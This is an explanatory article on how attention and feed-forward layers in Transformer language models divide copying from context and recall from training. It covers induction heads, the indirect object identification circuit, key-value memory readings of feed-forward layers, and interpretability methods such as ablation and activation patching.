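# What attention layers and feed-forward layers each do in a Transformer: copying from context and recalling from memory

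## How a Transformer layer works and how researchers test what its parts do

A Transformer is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all other current language models are Transformers. Attention layers and feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) alternate through the network and hold most of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often say that attention layers copy from the prompt and feed-forward layers recall what the model learned in training. Part of this summary follows from how engineers design the network. The rest is a claim about what training produces, which only experiments can test.

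### From tokens to a prediction

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It first looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token on the list. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a current open model with 202,048 tokens on its list and vectors of 6,656 numbers each. After this lookup, the vector for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

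Each position in the text now has its own vector, and the vectors travel up through the network (52 attention layers and 52 feed-forward layers in Muse Glimmer). No layer replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream, and they treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Writing $h$ for the vectors at all positions, one attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it do this:

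$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(h)$$

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{FeedForward}(h)$$

(Both lines leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each layer reads it.)

After the last layer, an output matrix $W_U$ multiplies the final vector to give one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) shows that, because the final vector is a sum, $W_U$ can be applied to each part separately. This splits the score for "Rome" into a term from the embedding and a term from each attention head and each feed-forward layer. Much of the evidence about what each part does relies on this split. However, a late layer's term depends on what earlier layers wrote, so a large term does not mean that the answer originated in that layer.

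An attention layer consists of heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in Muse Glimmer. Consider one head at position $i$. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix $W_Q$ to form a query, and multiplies the vector at each position $j$, up to and including $i$, by a matrix $W_K$ to form keys. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight $a_{ij}$ on that position:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j$$

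The second formula gives what the head adds at position $i$, which is a weighted mixture of the vectors at the positions it attended to, after two more matrices have transformed them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the phrase "A scared, winged creature". A head at "creature" might give high weight to adjectives, here "scared" and "winged", and add information from both, so that "fly" or "huddle" becomes a more likely next word than "debate".

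Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula splits into two parts. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (the QK circuit) determine where the head attends, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ (the OV circuit) determine what it writes. The OV circuit is also a bottleneck. In Muse Glimmer, it reduces 6,656 numbers to $d_{\text{head}} = 128$ before expanding them again, so a head that "copies" a token passes on a narrow, transformed part of its vector.

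A feed-forward layer has a plainer structure. One matrix expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, a nonlinear function $\sigma$ silences or weakens the units that respond poorly, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original size:

$$\text{FeedForward}(h_i) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_i + b_1) + b_2$$

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes a feed-forward layer's output as a sum over hidden units. Each unit has input weights, which determine what activates it, and output weights, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Beckmann and Queloz give the idealised example of a unit that fires when "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" are both present, with output weights that push towards "in San Francisco". They add that real concepts rarely line up with single units like this. The memory view calls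 a unit's input weights a key and its output weights a value. These are easy to confuse with the keys and values in attention, but an attention head computes its keys and values from each prompt, while those of a feed-forward layer are parameters that stay fixed after training.

### What the design guarantees and what training decides

The index $j$ appears in the attention formula but not in the feed-forward formula, so only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. This holds for every model of this design, whatever its training data.

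Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, only an embedding and an output matrix. At best, it can learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding feed-forward layers would not let it use tokens before the current one. If a prediction depends on an earlier word, some attention head carried information forward from that word. Some of Muse Glimmer's attention layers reach back only 2,048 tokens, so later positions get older information indirectly through those layers or from the layers without a limit.

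Feed-forward layers also respond to context. By the time one of them reads the vector at "Bridge", attention may already have added information from "Golden" and "Gate" to it. Attention heads can in principle store facts too, since $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices, just as $W_1$ and $W_2$ are. Beckmann and Queloz accept that a head can use $W_V$ and $W_O$ to recall information while it routes information, but they still regard feed-forward layers as the main place for recall, partly because those layers are larger.

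A Transformer's wiring determines which layers can move information between positions, but not which layers copy and which recall from memory. Training starts from random weights and rewards only better prediction. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) tests how much these roles depend on the architecture by training models without feed-forward layers. At the same depth, these models had a loss 0.47 nats higher than models with feed-forward layers. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, so this increase means that the typical probability drops by a little over a third. Some of the gap must reflect size, since removing layers also removes parameters. With equal training computation, the gap was 0.26 nats. Feed-forward layers clearly improve prediction, but the attention-only models still learned, and an analysis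 of their weights indicated that storage had moved elsewhere in the network. These results fit the idea that training puts memory in feed-forward layers when they are available, and are hard to reconcile with the stronger idea that memory belongs there by design.

The feed-forward layer's size is one reason it might store what the model recalls. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) gives the usual parameter count for a vector of length $d$. Attention has four $d \times d$ matrices, or about $4d^2$ parameters per layer. A feed-forward layer with $4d$ hidden units has two $d \times 4d$ matrices, or $8d^2$ parameters, which is two thirds of the total.

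Newer designs change these shares. Many models let several heads use the same key and value matrices, which makes the attention layer smaller. Many also use gated feed-forward layers, which have a third matrix that scales each hidden unit up or down. Llama 2's hidden layer is narrower to compensate, which keeps the feed-forward layer at about $8d^2$ parameters, but Muse Glimmer's is not narrowed as much. Mixture-of-experts models change the shares most. They replace each feed-forward layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each token, as *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains. In the larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each such layer has 128 experts and the router picks four.

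| Model | Attention parameters | Feed-forward parameters | Feed-forward share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design, per layer | $4d^2$ | $8d^2$ | 67% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, per layer | about 85 million | about 399 million | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b, all parameters | 0.96 billion | 114.71 billion | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b, in use for any one token | 0.96 billion | about 3.6 billion | 79% |

Feed-forward weights hold about 99% of gpt-oss-120b's capacity, but the balance between attention and feed-forward weights used for any given token is close to Muse Glimmer's (last row). Capacity also doesn't reveal what the weights store.

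### How researchers test what a part does

The dispute concerns two sources of knowledge, the prompt and the model's weights. If the prompt is "Maria moved to Lisbon last year. Maria now lives in", the model can copy the answer from the text. To complete "The Colosseum is in the city of", it has to use information stored in its weights during training, because "Rome" appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers call the first kind of task extractive and the second abstractive. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since copying also depends on weights that learned how to copy. A greater difficulty is that the output alone often doesn't show which source the model used. If the prompt has already mentioned that the Colosseum is in Rome, a model that answers "Rome" may have copied the word, recalled it, or done both. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings or interfere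 with them.

In ablation, the bluntest intervention, the researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and checks what the model can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. If performance collapses, the model needed the component, but the ablation doesn't show what for. Ablating a layer while the model reads "The Colosseum is in" may have removed the identity of the landmark, the cue that a place should follow, or even the fact that the text is in English. If performance doesn't change, the component may still matter, because others may compensate for its loss. Researchers have found backup heads that have little effect until an important head fails and then perform its function. In one study, compensation made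 up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation would show less than a third of what the component normally contributes.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Both prompts have the same language and sentence structure, so the comparison doesn't measure the effects of either. For the same reason, patching can't detect components that respond the same way to both prompts, and its results hold only for the kind of prompts the researcher tried.

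The result also depends on the direction of the swap. Putting an activation from a normal run into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and doing the reverse tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a feed-forward unit responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If the prompt is corrupted with random words, restoring the unit's output is enough to bring back "Prize", but restoring the head's output is not, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the feed-forward layer produced the answer without attention. Running the experiment in the other direction finds both parts, since corrupting either one breaks the completion.

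Patching and ablation can also contradict each other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that there are cases with two or more components where patching any one of them flips the output but ablating any one of them does not. Two studies that disagree about whether a layer matters may therefore both be right if they used different kinds of intervention.

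Vocabulary projection reads a network's internal vectors without changing them. The researcher takes a vector from the middle of the network, either the residual stream or the output of a single component, multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$, and looks at which tokens score highest. If "Rome" first ranks near the top halfway through the network, that suggests the answer formed around there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point to two weaknesses. Early layers may encode information in a form that the output matrix cannot decode, so a token's absence is only weak evidence that the information is missing. A high score shows that a token can be decoded from the vector, but not that later layers use it. Researchers can use projection to form hypotheses, but they need interventions to confirm them.

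On the copying view, attention heads find relevant material earlier in the prompt and repeat it. The best-known example is induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. On the memory view, feed-forward layers store associations from training and add them to the residual stream when a matching pattern appears. Both views can be true of the same model because they concern different parts. Barez and colleagues endorse a version of both, saying that attention "primarily" routes information and feed-forward layers "often" retrieve facts. The views conflict only over particular predictions. When a model answers "Rome", for example, it may be unclear whether the word came from a feed-forward layer, the weights of an attention head or the prompt. A head that stores facts, or a feed-forward layer that selects among candidates in the prompt,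 would be evidence against the claim that the two roles are exclusive, but not against the claim that they are typical.

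## The copying view: attention heads find and repeat material from the prompt

A Transformer's design guarantees that attention heads move information between positions, but what they move depends on training. Elhage and colleagues trained models with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, then multiplied out the weights to see what the heads had learned. Most heads in the one-layer models had learned to copy, making a token in the prompt more likely to appear again. In the two-layer models, pairs of heads combined into a circuit that can repeat whole sequences. Elhage and colleagues report that much larger models form the same kind of circuit.

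### Reading a head from its weights

The QK circuit and the OV circuit each reduce to a single matrix. Before scaling and the softmax, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j) = h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, h_j = h_i^\top W_{QK}\, h_j$$

A head's attention pattern depends on its query and key matrices only through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, so two heads with different matrices attend identically if their products agree. Similarly, the head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors $W_{OV} h_j$, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Neither product constrains the other, so training could completely change what a head outputs without changing its attention pattern.

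Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running an attention-only model once, saving every attention weight $a_{ij}$, and then running it again with the saved weights. Fixing the weights removes the softmax, the only nonlinear step apart from normalisation, so the second run is linear and each earlier token contributes separately to the prediction.

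In a model with one attention layer, the heads read nothing but embeddings. Let $t_j$ be a vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, so that $h_j = W_E t_j$. The scores for the next token are then

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{\text{heads}}\ \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(W_U W_{OV} W_E)\, t_j$$

A model with no layers has only the first term, so it can only learn which token tends to follow which (bigrams). Each head adds a matrix $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the change in one possible next token's score when the head attends to a particular earlier token. A second matrix of the same size, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, shows how strongly each token attends to every other. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, but a researcher can work out what the head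 does from the largest ones.

If attending to a token raises that same token's score, its entry on the diagonal of $M$ is positive. A perfect copier would be a multiple of the identity matrix, but the narrow middle of the OV circuit rules that out: a head with 64 internal dimensions can't treat 50,000 tokens independently. Attending to one token therefore tends to raise the scores of similar tokens too. Eigenvalues summarise this kind of group copying. If

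$$M v = \lambda v, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

then $v$ is a weighted set of tokens (plural words, for instance) whose presence raises the scores of that same set. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many that are complex. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model were copying, and the largest entries in the matrices pointed the same way.

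Elhage and colleagues don't treat the eigenvalue test as conclusive. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues show that tokens raise their own scores on average, not that every token does. For example, the matrix with rows (3, −4) and (1, −1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but one of its diagonal entries is negative. The test may also miss a looser kind of copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form.

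### What one layer can copy

A head in a one-layer model links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a skip-trigram, since any amount of text can separate the first two tokens. Most of the copying heads attend from the current token back to tokens that could plausibly come next, and then raise the scores of those tokens. Some handle words that split into different tokens depending on whether a space precedes them. " Ralph" with a space in front is often a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". At "R", these heads attend back to " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph".

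Because the two circuits are separate, a head can also make a particular kind of mistake. Suppose one head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Once it attends to "keep", what it writes depends only on "keep", so it must promote both "mind" and "bay" after either "in" or "at", including in the wrong phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights. These errors are good evidence for the QK–OV analysis, because the looser description of attention as "looking at relevant words" gives no reason to expect them.

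The attention heads in the models that gave rise to the copying view also stored a few associations learned in training. One skip-trigram predicts "nes" after "K" when "Israel" appears earlier in the prompt, as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. The prompt contains no "nes" to copy, so the head's weights must hold the association.

### The induction circuit, step by step

A single attention layer can't look up what followed a word earlier in the same text. The attention score for a position depends on the token there and the current token, and nothing at that position records what came before it. A head can learn which words usually follow "Mrs", but it can't search for the word that followed "Mrs" two paragraphs ago.

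Heads in a second layer can use the output of first-layer heads in their queries, keys or values. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied most closely, the important connection was through the keys. One first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, called induction heads, used its output to determine where to attend.

If each word is one token, the text "Mrs Dursley smiled and Mrs" has the form A B … A, where A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley".

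First, the previous-token head attends one step back from every position and writes the identity of the token it finds there. It can write this into a different part of the residual stream from the one that holds the position's own token, so both remain readable. Next, the induction head forms a query from the final "Mrs" and compares it with keys that come from the previous-token head's output:

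| Position | Token | What the previous-token head has written | Match with the query "Mrs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | nothing useful | weak |
| 2 | Dursley | "Mrs" came before | strong |
| 3 | smiled | "Dursley" came before | weak |
| 4 | and | "smiled" came before | weak |
| 5 | Mrs | "and" came before | weak |

The match falls on position 2, one step after the first "Mrs", because the keys encode each token's predecessor. The induction head's OV circuit then copies the attended token, which raises the score of "Dursley". This output depends only on the identity of "Dursley", which the search did not use.

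In symbols, the term that drives the induction head's attention is

$$\text{score}_{ij} \approx h_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\; W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\; h_{j-1}$$

where the superscripts mark the induction head and the previous-token head. For the circuit to work, the combined matrix in the middle has to match each token with itself, and the induction head's own OV circuit has to copy. Both should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, and every induction head in the model did. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads partly for the size of the connection between the two layers, but a large connection needn't be a positive one, so the explanation could have failed this test.

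In another test, the model was given a random sequence of tokens three times in a row. Statistics about which words go together are useless on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. Unlike the one-layer copying heads, they don't rely on learned expectations about plausible next words.

GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, adds a position vector to each token's embedding. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs that GPT-2 gets the same behaviour as the two-head circuit by another method. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Because the method can vary, the paper defines induction heads by their behaviour. On repeated random text, the head must attend to the token that followed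 the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's score.

Researchers usually measure the attention half of this definition with an induction score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ tokens followed by an exact repeat of it, and computes for each head

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

The token at position $N+k$ first occurred at position $k$, so $k+1$ is the position just after its first occurrence. A score of 1 means the head puts all its attention there throughout the second copy. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. However, the score doesn't measure the head's output. One head in Olsson and colleagues' largest model scored 0.85 on a similar attention measure but only 0.20 on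 copying. When the prompt gave a sentence in English, French and German, this head attended from each word to the next word's counterpart in an earlier version of the sentence, and its output on the whole favoured the correct translation.

### Evidence from training and ablation

Olsson and colleagues tried to show that induction heads matter for more than literal repetition. They measured in-context learning by the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, since a model that uses the prompt well should predict later tokens better. They followed 34 models through training, including some with only attention layers and some with up to 13 billion parameters.

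In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared suddenly, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, so the model typically assigns the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it assigns the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed none of these changes. The changes in individual predictions also look like copying. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing repeated names such as "Dursley". They became worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

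The timing alone can't show that induction heads caused the improvement. Models may first learn to combine layers at this point, which would make many other mechanisms possible along with induction heads. The larger models also had only 14 or 15 snapshots from all of training, so the timing of the two changes can be compared only roughly.

To get beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head's key at position $j$ is a blend of the ordinary keys for that position and the one before it:

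$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. Every head thus gets information about the preceding token that it would otherwise need a previous-token head to supply. If induction drives the improvement, one-layer models should now show it and two-layer models should show it earlier, and both predictions held. However, the change could also have helped other mechanisms that use the preceding token, and Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning.

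Ablations gave more direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000, each time removing one head and measuring in-context learning again. Some heads had to be responsible for this learning, since only attention moves information between positions. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, and removing most of the other heads increased the score.

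For small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence causal and strong that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and that they account for most of it. In small models with feed-forward layers, ablations also show that the heads contribute, but their share is harder to determine because removing a head changes the input to later feed-forward layers and may disrupt computations in which the head had no real role. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the large models, where the evidence for a majority share is correlational. Barez and colleagues describe the mechanism as more complex in larger models, although it still retrieves tokens by matching repeated sequences. Few-shot tasks, where the prompt gives several worked examples, may depend more on other heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that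 removing "function-vector" heads, which carry a summary of the task, hurt performance on these tasks more than removing induction heads did.

### Copying a name without a repeated phrase

Induction needs a phrase that has begun to repeat. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", but "Mary" hasn't previously followed "to". Completing such sentences is called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads, does this with a circuit of about two dozen heads.

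Roughly, the circuit finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice and copies the remaining one. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Previous-token and induction heads contribute to the same signal, so induction heads here help detect a repetition rather than supply the answer. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads read the signal and change the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The name-movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit also has backup name-movers, and negative name-movers that make the name the others promote less likely.

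This extends the copying view considerably, because attention heads detect the repetition, choose between two candidates and carry the chosen word to the output. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) also incidentally separates induction from other copying. When the pattern A B … A was changed to C B … A, induction heads kept between −1% and 4% of their direct push towards B, while other copying heads kept between 7% and 26%. The effect of these other heads therefore depended mostly, but not entirely, on the cue.

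It is less clear how general the indirect-object circuit is. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports from companion work that models from different families, each using about a billion parameters per token, rely on different attention patterns for the same task. They may all solve it by copying, but we can't assume they use the same sequence of heads as GPT-2 small.

### Recent ablations and their controls

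If the account of the induction circuit is right, removing the previous-token heads should stop the copying, even though these heads don't copy the answer themselves. Xu tested this on 2,000 sequences of the form filler, A, B, filler, A, where A and B were random tokens and the correct continuation was B. Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, ranked B first in 4.05% of the sequences. This dropped to 0.25% when Xu removed the three heads with the strongest induction pattern, and to 0% when Xu instead removed eight other heads, all previous-token heads. A previous-token head can't copy B by itself, because the token before the final A is filler. The result is therefore what one would expect if the induction heads depend on the previous-token heads to find B.

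Removing a random set of heads from the same layers left accuracy at 4.40%, slightly above the original figure. This control may be unreliable. Xu also reports 4.40% for the control for removing the three induction heads, so the random set may have had fewer than eight heads. Removing random heads also has erratic effects in this model. When Xu drew eight new random sets as controls for a larger group of induction heads, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, and Xu could not explain the increases. Still, none of these sets reduced accuracy to zero.

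Removing nine previous-token heads from OLMo 1B, which comes from a different developer, lowered its accuracy from 1.00% to 0%, while removing random heads instead gave 2.20%. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, removing eight such heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads also lowered it to 1.30%, so much of that drop isn't specific to the circuit. Because all the starting accuracies are low, these experiments can show whether copying survives at all, but not how much of it each group of heads provides.

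In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) calculated from the weights alone how closely each head's output lines up with what each later head reads, then grouped heads with strong connections. In GPT-2 small, one group of 30 heads contained all five of the strongest induction heads and two of the three name-movers. The same previous-token head had the strongest key connection to all five induction heads. When Wang showed the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again, the loss was normally 12.4 nats lower on the second copy, which is nearly perfect copying.

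Replacing the outputs of the five induction heads with their averages reduced this gain by 60.8%, and doing the same to the whole group reduced it by 94.7%. For random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, the reductions were 0.5% and 1.9%. When Wang removed only the other 25 heads in the group, the gain fell by 72.9%, so the reductions for the two parts add up to well over 100%, and each part seems able to do some of what the other does. The previous-token head is a clearer example. Removing it alone reduced the gain by 1.9%, and removing the other 24 non-induction heads reduced it by 13.5%, but removing all 25 reduced it by 72.9%. Presumably some of the 24 supply similar information when the main previous-token head is missing.

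The results for other models show how easily one can miss redundancy of this kind:

| Model | Gain destroyed by removing the five strongest induction heads | By removing the whole group (number of heads) | By removing as many random heads from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% (30) | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% (47) | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% (184) | 23.9% |
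| Pythia 160M | 60.0% | 86.2% (25) | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% (443) | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7% | 101.3% (32) | 63.5% |

A figure above 100% means that the second copy became harder to predict than the first. In GPT-2 medium and large, removing the five heads that look most like induction heads has little effect. The group result holds up well in GPT-2 medium, but it is less informative in models with larger groups. Pythia 2.8B's group contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so it hardly identifies a circuit. The GPT-Neo result is inconclusive because removing random heads does most of the same damage.

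Ordinary training seems to spread copying over many heads partly because the architecture has no dedicated part for it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models of the same size, yet had only 4 induction heads in the rest of the network, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

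Feed-forward layers also affect copying. *Reading Without a Reader* found that removing the top induction head hurt a synthetic copying task in small open models, but removing the feed-forward layer beside it hurt about as much or more. In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, the losses on its copying measure were 1.41 for the head and 2.16 for the feed-forward layer. The comparison is uneven because it sets a whole layer against one head, and feed-forward layers do many things that a model needs for any task. In a more selective test, Wang removed the 1,000 feed-forward units, out of nearly 37,000, with the strongest connections into GPT-2 small's five induction heads. This destroyed 19.5% of the copying gain, against 0.1% for random units. Removing only the top 100 destroyed less than 1%. These units can't fetch a token from another position, but they may help prepare the vectors that the induction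 heads compare and copy.

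## The memory view: feed-forward layers as stores of learned associations

According to the memory view, a model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" gets the word mainly from its feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that a feed-forward layer has almost the same equation as a key–value memory, and they examined a trained model to see what its keys and values contained.

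### The layer as a weighted sum of values

Leaving out the bias terms, Geva and colleagues write the layer as

$$FF(x) = f(x\cdot K^\top)\cdot V$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position, written as a row of $d$ numbers. Each hidden unit has one row in $K$, its key $k_i$, and one row in $V$, its value $v_i$. Multiplying $x$ by $K^\top$ gives the dot product of $x$ with each key. The function $f$ then acts on each result separately. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, $f$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix gives a weighted sum of the matrix's rows, so the layer's output is

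$$FF(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x\cdot k_i)$$

Each key and its value form a memory slot, and the coefficient $m_i$ sets how much of the value the slot adds.

A toy example is a layer with three slots and vectors of two numbers. The first number is large when the text is about ancient Rome, and the second is large when a city name should come next. After "The Colosseum is in the city of", let $x = (2, 1)$. The output matrix has the weights (1, 1) for "Rome", (1.5, 0) for "gladiators" and (0, 1.5) for "London".

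| Slot | Key $k_i$ | $x\cdot k_i$ | $m_i$ | Value $v_i$ | Value's scores for "Rome", "gladiators", "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | 1, 1.5, 0 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1.5 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 2) | 1, −1.5, 3 |

The output is 2(1, 0) + 2(0, 1) + 0(−1, 2) = (2, 2), which gives "Rome" a score of 4 and the other two words 3 each. "Rome" scores highest even though it is not the top-scoring word for any single slot. Without ReLU, slot 3 would have a coefficient of −1, the output would be (3, 0), and "gladiators" would score highest, with 4.5.

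Earlier key–value memory designs use a softmax for $f$, which makes the coefficients sum to one. A feed-forward layer doesn't have this constraint, so many slots can be fully active at once, or none. Otherwise the equations are the same. But the feed-forward equation also holds for a layer with random weights, so it isn't evidence that a layer has stored any associations. That depends on what training puts into $K$ and $V$.

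### What activates the keys

Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 slots, for a total of 65,536. The researchers sampled ten slots from each layer and calculated how strongly every prefix (opening stretch) of every training sentence activated each of the 160 sampled slots' keys. Graduate students then looked at the 25 prefixes that activated each key most. They described any pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 and classed it as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

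The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes matched at least one pattern. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to text that ends partway through a time range, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Shallow patterns were more common in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. An automated test on 1,600 keys found that deleting the last token of a prefix changed a key's activation more than deleting the first, though deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

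This is good evidence that keys detect recognisable patterns, at least when they respond most strongly. But it covers only 25 of roughly 100 million prefixes per key, and one student judged each key. The average of 3.6 patterns per key also fits poorly with the idea that each slot holds one memory. For example, most of the top prefixes for one key in layer 5 end in "press", but some are about pressing buttons and others about journalists.

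### What the values predict

If a slot stores an association, its value should promote the tokens that tend to follow the pattern that activates its key. Geva and colleagues tested this by projecting each slot's value onto the vocabulary and comparing the top-ranked token with the one that followed the training prefix that activated the key most strongly. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11 onward but never exceeded 3.5% of slots.

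A token picked at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time, so 3.5% is nearly nine thousand times chance. But chance is a lenient standard because some words are so common that a value that always promoted "the" would match several per cent of next words in English text. Individual slots provide stronger evidence. Geva and colleagues took the 100 values that put the most probability on a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, the token followed at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes. One value promoted "part", which followed 92% of its key's top prefixes, as in "owing in large part". Another promoted "jail", which followed only 4%. Some upper-layer slots therefore come close to storing a phrase and its continuation, but for most of the 100 values, the promoted token followed none of the key's top prefixes.

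The failure in the lower layers may occur because vocabulary projection doesn't work there, as Geva and colleagues suggest, or because the slots do something other than predict the next word. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some evidence against the first explanation, though from newer models. Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of individual neurons (hidden units) to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

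### One prediction, many slots

To see how slots combine, Geva and colleagues ran the model on 4,000 prefixes from text outside the training set. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 slots were active at a time. In at least about 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's whole output was not the top token of any single slot. Most outputs are therefore compromises, like "Rome" in the toy example. When a slot's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual slots may store very common continuations whole.

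These numbers limit the memory view more than the others do. In this network, at least, looking up "Rome" in a single slot would be an exception.

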